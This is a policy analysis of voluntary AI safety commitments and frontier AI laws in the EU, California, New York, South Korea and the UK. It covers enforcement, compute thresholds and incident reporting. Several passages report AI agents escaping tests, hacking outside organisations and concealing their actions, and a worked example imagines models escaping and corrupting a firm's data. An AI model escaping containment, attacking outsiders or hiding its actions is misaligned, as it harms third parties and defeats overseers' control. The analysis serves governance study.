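These figures are approximate, because a language model did much of the coding and Zhu was the only person who coded the changes by hand. They are still relevant to the Seoul commitments, which allow a company to change its approach only if it explains the change publicly. xAI published no explanation for any of the four revisions Zhu examined, which is hard to reconcile with that condition.

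### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports on a model's abilities and safety tests. According to TIME, Google published a short card 22 days later and added detailed test results on 28 April. Google mentioned external testers in the update but did not name them.

On 29 August, 60 UK parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI UK organised their letter, and the signatories included a former defence secretary, Lord Browne, as well as members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), they asked Google DeepMind to:

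1. treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
2. publish a timetable for future safety reports
3. name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, and say when they do so

Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that AISI and other outside testers had checked the model. It also told TIME that it had given AISI the model only after the release. In April, a Google executive had explained the missing report by calling the release "experimental". She said the company had run its safety tests and would publish a model card when the model went into full production.

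Google's defence that the model was "experimental" is weak, because it had already offered the model to all its free users. It has a reasonable case on timing, though. The Seoul signatories promised to be transparent about how they assess risks but set no date for publishing the results, so a report that came five weeks late did not clearly break the promise. Fortune (2025) argued that the release also fell short of Google's White House commitment to report on its most powerful models.

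The parliamentarians had a stronger case about outside testing. In Seoul, Google had agreed to explain how, if at all, governments were involved in assessing its models. Google did not confirm AISI's role until five months after the release. AISI also had no chance to find a problem before the public began using the model, although the Seoul text requires outside evaluation only "as appropriate".

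The delay mattered because Google reported in the model card, as quoted by Tech Policy Press, that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the "early warning alert threshold" for help with serious cyberattacks. The public had been using the model for at least three weeks before Google disclosed this.

Other companies had behaved similarly. TIME reported that OpenAI had also taken 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and that xAI had published none for Grok 4. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) adds that OpenAI declined to publish one for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". PauseAI UK's director said the group had singled out Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London.

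### Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy with a third version that no longer includes this commitment.

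Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore lists strong safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

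Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had moved slowly and come to care more about competitiveness. A single company might be unable to provide some safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers.

Under the new policy, Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model could make a strong case that the model was safe. The policy doesn't commit Anthropic to a delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is when a promise to pause would matter most.

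Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that Anthropic was no longer committed to holding back potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, were also critical at first. They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks and might give rivals an excuse to weaken their own policies. A real pause would also have sent governments a much stronger warning than a critical report.

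On reflection, Williams and Freund became more favourable to the new version of Anthropic's policy. A footnote in the previous version already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protections. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally. Williams and Freund concluded that honesty about the company's limits was better than a promise it would not keep.

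This defence of Anthropic is fair, but it is uncomfortable for governments. Williams and Freund had already thought the company was unlikely to pause. If they were right, well-informed outsiders did not expect Anthropic to keep the industry's best-known promise.

It is less clear whether Anthropic also broke its Seoul commitment. The promise not to deploy has no exception for what competitors do, and the new policy contradicts its spirit. But the Seoul text allows changes that a company explains publicly, and Anthropic explained this one at length. However, Zhu found 86 material changes in the new version and judged that Anthropic had not fully identified 58 of them.

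One change concerned AI that can do AI research. Under the old policy, once a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make a formal case that it had reduced the risks. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its latest model had not reached this point, but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it removed the threshold. The next threshold applies when a model could compress two years of past AI progress into one, and it no longer commits the company to making that case.

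### Why is compliance hard to judge?

Much of the difficulty comes from the wording. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the Seoul commitments, including in the passages on testing during training and on outside evaluation. The White House commitments were even looser in places. For example, companies promised to work on "protecting children". Wang's team gave Meta the point for its partnerships with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on Meta's platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. The team's two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, partly because the wording was ambiguous.

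Companies also choose the thresholds they are supposed to respect, and can change them. xAI put specific thresholds in a draft framework but dropped them from the final version. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, released between the two versions, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattacks. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. Anthropic itself argued that costly safeguards gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one.

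Even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. In October 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. That sounds close to the company's new threshold for AI research, but METR used a different baseline and looked only at well-specified tasks. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the threshold has been met.

No agreed auditor exists to settle such disputes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes companies that define safety, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results, without having to justify their decisions in any forum. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished some safety tests three days late and had left standard techniques out of others. These lapses were minor, and the company deserves credit for reporting them, but outsiders would otherwise have had little chance of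 discovering them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that third parties rigorously assess leading AI companies. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by promising a yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. Under the February policy, though, it needed an outside review of a risk report only if the report covered a highly capable model and the company had heavily redacted the public version. Anthropic later gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request such reviews.

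### Have the promises changed what companies do?

There is good evidence that at least some companies have. Anthropic says its policy forced it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it switched on these stricter safeguards in May 2025. Its account is plausible because the policy made the safeguards a condition of releasing more capable models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within months of Anthropic's, and other companies followed after the Seoul summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all the policies it compared provided for testing for dangerous capabilities, stronger protection of model weights, and conditions for halting development or deployment.

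The frameworks also gave legislators an example to work from. California, New York and the EU have since required developers to produce them, which would have been harder if no company had tried it first.

Public promises can also help outsiders. The parliamentarians had no law to use against Google, but they could quote a text it had signed, and the company then disclosed when AISI had received Gemini. Without Google's own framework, the model would have had no early-warning threshold to pass.

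It is harder to show that the promises caused the better behaviour. In Wang's study, the companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that joined in September averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. Companies also have commercial reasons to do some of what they promised. For example, all 16 reported what their models could do, which helps to advertise the models.

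Companies also sometimes show restraint without having promised it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment and removed references to cyber operations from its policy. Two months later it withheld Mythos because of the model's hacking skills, although nothing in its published thresholds seems to have required it to.

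## How do binding laws differ from official statements?

By December 2026 the European Union, California and South Korea had laws in force that place safety duties on developers of frontier AI, and New York's law was due to start on 1 January 2027. Companies had already promised much of what these laws require, including written safety policies and risk assessments, but an authority can now demand the documents and penalise a company that lies or stays silent. The EU can also force a dangerous model off its market. None of the four laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

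### The EU AI Act

The AI Act reaches further than the other three. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can then argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that it thinks does.

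Developers of these models must:

- evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- protect the models and the computers they run on from attack
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", in the words of Article 55, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes

The Act does not define "undue delay" in days, but a Code of Practice published in July 2025 does. Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and the rest have to show compliance another way. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

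| What happened | First report due under the Code |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The time limit runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. Signatories also have to assess four named risks, including loss of control, for every covered model. They have to give the AI Office a safety framework, and a report on each model before releasing it. They normally have to let independent experts evaluate the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Mistral, one of the Seoul signatories without a published framework, would have to give the AI Office one for any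 model above the threshold.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now request documents, obtain access to a model to test it, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

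The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked outside organisations during the summer (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In late November the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), and it had not announced a fine.

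### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Most of the duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. It must review the framework every year, publish any change within 30 days, and every three months send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of the risks from its internal use of its models (Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*). It must also publish the results of its risk assessments with each new model. The quarterly assessment is unusual and useful because it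 covers the period before release. The AI Security Institute has warned that much of the danger now arises in that period.

Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Few incidents qualify, though. A loss of control counts only if it causes "death or bodily injury", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. A developer must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. Finally, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

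California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of the state's AI safety law. A company can violate the law by failing to follow its own published framework, so a court can enforce the promises it made there. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law in this way by not publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

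### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act began as a tougher bill and ended up close to California's law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's or veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, reached a compromise that removed the ban on risky releases.

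The final version, signed by Hochul on 27 March 2026, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and $500 million revenue test. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept two important differences. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The state's Department of Financial Services also gets a dedicated office that can write further rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), so New York could tighten the law without new legislation.

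### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Most of it concerns promoting the industry, labelling AI-generated content and managing "high-impact" uses such as hiring and medical care. A shorter part applies to developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. They must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry.

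The ministry can inspect a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. For a company with billions in revenue, an inspection matters much more than a fine, because the largest administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The ministry also said it would impose no fines for at least the first year.

| Law | Compute threshold | In force | Enforcer | Maximum fine | Enforcement so far |
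|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵, or by designation | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | European Commission, through the AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Requests for information; questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | January 2026 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | An allegation against OpenAI; no known penalty |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | January 2027 | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | Not yet in force |
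| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ | January 2026 | Science ministry | 30 million won | Grace period on fines |

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The UK, the United States and the EU signed the same day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. Signing does not make the treaty's duties binding. The treaty takes effect only once five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it, and by June 2025 none had. American ratification looks unlikely while the Trump administration rejects global governance of AI.

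Countries that ratify the treaty must ensure that AI used by public bodies, or by companies acting for them, respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess the risks, give people a way to challenge decisions, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. For the rest of the private sector, each country can either apply the treaty's rules directly or address the risks by other means.

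The treaty omits most of the subjects compared here. It has no compute threshold, no duties specific to frontier developers and no deadline for reporting incidents, and it does not mention loss of control. It excludes national defence, lets states exempt national security, and mostly exempts research on systems not yet in use. A committee of the parties reviews how states apply it but cannot fine them. A state could comply fully with the treaty without having any rule that applied to the incidents of summer 2026.

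### Law and statement, duty by duty

| Duty | Statements and voluntary commitments | EU | California and New York | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Companies promised in Seoul to assess their models' risks | Developer must evaluate, including adversarially | Developer must publish risk assessments with new models, but chooses the tests | Developer must assess risks throughout the system's life |
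| Safety framework | Companies promised in Seoul to publish one | Code signatories must write one and give it to the AI Office | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Results go to the ministry; no duty to publish |
| Incident reporting | Paris Call signatories see "value" in prompt reports | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York; sooner if lives are at risk | Developer must monitor and respond; no fixed deadline for reports |
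| Outside checks | "As appropriate" | AI Office can test the model; Code normally requires independent evaluators | Developer describes how it uses outside evaluators | Ministry can inspect |
| Power to stop a release | Company's own promise, which it can change | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None in either law | Ministry can order a company to stop a violation |

The laws are most similar to the voluntary commitments in how they treat frameworks. In both cases the company writes its own framework, and California's SB 53 mainly adds a requirement to follow it. SB 53 would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment in February 2026, because the law lets a developer change its framework if it publishes and justifies the change. The law may even discourage ambitious commitments, since companies can reduce their risk of violating it by promising less.

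The EU's law adds most through outside checks. Companies that test models with AISI decide what to hand over, whereas the Commission can require access. Illinois has gone further in one respect, because its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026, requires large AI companies to have annual independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).

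### A worked example: two models and one accident

Suppose a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion trains one model with 3×10²⁵ operations and another with 2×10²⁶. The company sells its products in Europe and California, and has signed both the EU's Code and the Paris Call. Before either model is released, each escapes from an internal cybersecurity test, breaks into an outside firm's servers and corrupts its data, but nobody is hurt.

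Both models are well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for training, so the company should already have notified the Commission of both. Under the Code, it has five days to make a first report of each attack. If it does not, the Commission could fine it up to 3% of its turnover, or €300 million.

California's SB 53 does not require a report on the smaller model, however bad the accident, because the model is below the law's coverage threshold. The law covers the larger model, but the company probably doesn't have to report that accident either. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The company might have to report if the larger model had deceived its developer to escape, but even that is uncertain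 because of the law's exclusion for tests.

Suppose someone is injured because the firm's systems went down. If the accident involved the larger model, the firm would have 15 days to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the relevant authorities if lives were still in danger. The maximum penalty for failing to report it would be $1 million, about 0.01% of the firm's turnover. The firm still would not have to report an accident involving the smaller model, even if the injuries were the same.

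| | 3×10²⁵ model | 2×10²⁶ model | Maximum penalty for not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | First report within 5 days | First report within 5 days | €300 million |
| California, nobody hurt | No report | Probably no report | None |
| California, someone injured | No report | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million |
| UK | No report under any AI law | No report under any AI law | None |
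| Paris Call | Prompt report encouraged, no deadline | Prompt report encouraged, no deadline | None |

In the UK, the company could tell AISI, and probably would if it wanted to keep a good relationship with the institute. The attacked firm might have its own duties under data protection law. The Paris Call has no compute threshold, so it applies to both models.

The EU row is less certain than it appears, because both accidents happened before release. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and lawyers told Euronews that this puts such testing outside the Act. The Commission disagrees. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), it says the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that he sees no clear consensus, since the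 Act is product legislation built around the moment when a company puts something on the market.

The Commission has the stronger argument about the law's purpose. A duty to assess systemic risk before release would make little sense if it began only at release, and the risks of escape arise largely during testing. The wording of the exclusion is still an obstacle, and a company facing a €300 million fine would certainly raise it in court. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Maarten Herbosch and Hannes Bastians conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

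It can also be unclear what counts as serious. The Act's definition, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. Corrupted data on one firm's servers may or may not be serious harm to property. The Code lists cyberattacks explicitly, so a company that signed it has less room to dispute whether an attack counts than one that did not.

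### Do compute thresholds cover the right models?

Figures published by Anthropic's chief science officer on 4 December 2026 suggest that the 10²⁶ threshold is badly placed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and in many cases considerably fewer. Anthropic staff later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it is close to the quantity that SB 53 counts.

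If so, most of Anthropic's models that year were not "frontier models" under the laws of California, New York or South Korea. The company would not have had to publish a risk assessment for them or report an injury they caused. It publishes such assessments anyway, but under voluntary commitments.

The gap is narrower than it sounds, for two reasons. First, Kaplan's statement covers most models, not all. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forum user Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more computation. One such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, which must publish a framework. Second, the EU's threshold would still cover a model trained with, say, 5×10²⁵ operations.

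The American laws do not cover a company that never uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, even if its models are as capable as Anthropic's. Building capable models within that limit will become easier as algorithms improve. At the rate of improvement the UK government estimated in 2023, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in a little over three years, which does not exceed the European threshold either.

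In 2024, DSIT proposed thresholds that the government could adjust. EU law comes closest to this, because the Commission can change its threshold without a new law and can also designate a model based on its capabilities. California's technology department is to recommend updates to the definitions each year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them.

Kaplan also discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies pace themselves by pretraining loss instead of compute. Pretraining loss measures how well a raw model predicts text. The companies would agree not to pass certain levels until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Because loss measures what the computation achieved, a company could not use better algorithms to get around the limit. But pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in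 which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A law based on loss could therefore miss dangerous abilities gained at that stage.

A more basic problem is that regulators rely on developers to report how much computation they used. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. An outsider using those estimates would have overestimated how many models were covered.

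The revenue test also leaves a gap. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that trained a model with 2×10²⁶ operations would have to report incidents in California but would not have to publish a safety framework. Legislators wanted to spare small firms paperwork, which is sensible for most products, but the danger from a model that escapes has little to do with its developer's sales.

### How promises became law

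Much of the content of these laws came from voluntary texts. The clearest example is the safety framework, which appeared in the Seoul commitments before the EU's Code and SB 53 adopted it in 2025. California also adopted the 10²⁶ threshold that President Biden's executive order had used for its reporting duty.

California's legislature had first passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and to report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. Eight of the state's representatives in Congress took the unusual step of opposing it, according to Pho, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An expert group that Newsom convened then recommended the approach behind SB 53, which relies on companies' expertise but gives the state ways to check their claims.

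*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, defends that choice. It argues that policymakers face a dilemma because a law passed too early may entrench the wrong rules, while waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. DSIT's reasoning in 2024 was similar, except that California legally requires AI developers to provide the evidence, while the UK invites them to.

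The argument is persuasive about frameworks and risk assessments but weak about incidents. SB 53 was designed to produce evidence, yet it did not capture the most informative event of its first year because nobody was hurt. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that vetoing the first one had been a mistake. Even OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

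### Delay and self-assessment

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than five years before it could fine a frontier developer. In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares writes that the EU later acknowledged the company had not filed the report the Act required. The reporting duty was in force in May, but the Commission could not yet punish a breach of it. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

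Enforcement also requires staff. The unit that evaluates models for the Commission had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks the political backing, resources and expertise to use them quickly.

All four laws leave the first assessment of a model to the company that wants to sell it. In November the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, with researchers including Stuart Russell, complained to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to become able to verify claims about compute and test results, and to use its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They are right that a declaration nobody can check is not much better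 than a voluntary one. But a company can be penalized for a false declaration to a regulator, so its lawyers have a reason to review the declaration before submitting it.

Removal from the market also has limits. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a developer could say it had fixed the problem or switched models. The Commission also cannot withdraw a model that a company uses only in its own laboratories. Pandit suggested that regulators might instead restrict a model's internet access until its developer had dealt with the safety problem, which would at least address what went wrong in the summer.

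Older laws may fill some of the gaps. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating the Hugging Face hack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September. He sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its practices are a "public nuisance", an old legal idea usually applied to things like pollution (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified.

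No court has ruled on the claims. If Bonta wins, a general law will have done more to restrain a frontier developer than the state's AI law, which caps penalties at $1 million per violation. But lawsuits are slow and unpredictable, and most are filed after the damage is done.

Europe has fewer options of this kind. The Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls to replace it. The EU's updated product liability rules cover software, but Gori noted that manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. If an AI agent escaped, that defence would come close to excusing the manufacturer for the escape itself.

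### Federal pre-emption and the bills in Congress

Under the US Constitution, Congress could also override the American state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted by Mondaq. The order cannot repeal state laws, but it can lead to lawsuits, and the threat of them may make states more cautious.

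The order has not stopped states from enacting AI laws so far. Hochul and Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, both signed theirs after it was issued. Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Because Illinois and New York modelled their laws on California's, the states are approaching a common standard on their own, which weakens the complaint that companies face 50 different sets of rules.

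Three major proposals in Congress would regulate frontier AI nationally, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

- **FRONTIER Act** (Representative Lori Trahan): sets up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.
- **MONITOR Act** (Senator Adam Schiff): developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
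- **SAFE AI Act** (a discussion draft with one Republican backer): places government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to others, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

A fourth bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence outright. The MONITOR Act would give the United States the licensing power that all four existing laws lack. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing what happens inside a company before release.

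None of these bills is likely to pass soon. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January 2027. The Democrats, who won both chambers in November partly on concerns about AI and data centres, will then control the agenda, but they would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.

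## Has the UK's own test for legislating been met?

On the public evidence, the UK has met its own test for passing a narrow law requiring frontier developers to give AISI access to their models and to report serious incidents. The case for a power to stop a model's release is less complete, partly because nobody in government has defined how much risk would justify using it.

Ministers can reject this reading without contradicting DSIT's 2024 paper, because the five conditions depend on what ministers believe. The department promised to legislate "when we are confident that is the right thing to do" (quoted at the time by the law firm DAC Beachcroft). Ministers do not appear to have published an assessment against the conditions since. The paper, written under the Conservatives, does not bind the Labour government, but in January 2025, before most of the evidence below existed, Labour agreed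 that AI-specific legislation was required.

### The ten gaps in the UK's framework

The fullest case for a law is *Guardrails for growth*, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026. The committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. It praised AISI's work but found ten gaps in how the UK manages AI safety. The right-hand column below describes the UK's position at the time.

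| Gap | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Companies set their own thresholds |
| Legal powers to access models | AISI negotiates with each developer |
| Independent checks on safety claims | Companies mostly decide what outsiders may see |
| Controls on training, internal use and containment | No AI law covers the stage at which the summer's incidents happened |
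| Safety evidence before release | Developers need not show a British authority any |
| Compulsory incident reporting | Planned for essential services, not for AI developers as such |
| Power to restrict or halt a release | None on general safety grounds |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Developers may publish model weights, which they cannot then recall |
| Liability and redress | The law often holds the company using a model responsible, not its developer |
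| Protection for whistleblowers | The Paris Call promises confidential channels but creates no legal duty |

Access, incident reporting and the power to stop a release matter most for frontier AI. Suppose a company gives AISI a new model two weeks before launch, and AISI finds that it can help a novice with dangerous laboratory work. The company thinks its filters are good enough and launches on time. With a legal right of access, AISI could have insisted on seeing the final version and having enough time to test the filters. With compulsory reporting, ministers would hear if the company discovered that someone had got past the filters. But the government would need the power to stop the release to act on AISI's finding against the company's wishes. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ".

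The committee made recommendations on every gap. It also said that five approaches may be necessary together:

- targeted laws and regulations for known risks
- a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm
- digital rights, with protections and remedies for the public
- criminal penalties for people who misuse models to do harm
- international cooperation and a convention on AI safety

The duty to prevent harm is the most ambitious of the domestic proposals. It resembles existing British health and safety law, under which employers must protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable, and inspectors and courts judge whether they did enough. Parliament would not have to rewrite such a duty every time the technology changed. But someone would have to judge whether a developer had done enough, and AISI has the expertise but is not a regulator. Criminal penalties for misuse would do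 little about an agent that attacks a target that no person chose.

Governments normally reply to select committees within two months, so a response is due around the middle of January 2027.

### Are existing safeguards still adequate?

The best evidence that they are not is AISI's letter to Burnham, which warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times. Some of those methods failed in the summer's incidents. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face also took steps to conceal what they were doing. By October, Breese could cite reports of agents from American companies attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

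The government's strongest reply is Narayan's statement to Parliament that ordinary good security would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents. The government also announced a new capability for responding to incidents involving AI agents. On this view, the tools exist and companies need to use them properly.

That may be true, but it supports the case for a law. If well-funded developers had every reason to follow good practice and did not, the safeguards in place were inadequate, even if better ones might have worked. A legal duty is a common response when people know how to prevent an accident but do not always do so. The argument has a limit, because AISI, a public body, also had an incident.

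The condition for legislating looks met, though some people doubt that the danger is serious enough to need new safeguards. In early 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called fears of existential risk exaggerated and wanted more focus on cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation, according to IT Pro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*. That criticism is less relevant to the events of 2026, since AI agents were carrying out cyberattacks.

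### Can ministers rely on voluntary measures?

DSIT's condition refers to "all relevant parties", so a few cooperative companies are not enough. Narayan defends relying on them by citing AISI's access to the leading companies' models, which is a real achievement.

But AISI's access is incomplete. It has sometimes lacked the final version of a model or enough time to test it, and Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model. On 30 November, Liam Byrne raised Anthropic's redactions of METR's assessment with Burnham and asked whether the companies would accept the Prime Minister's four principles. In the transcript Byrne published, Burnham did not say they had agreed. He said some people in the industry had told the government "intervention is needed", because even they were worried that development was accelerating without guardrails.

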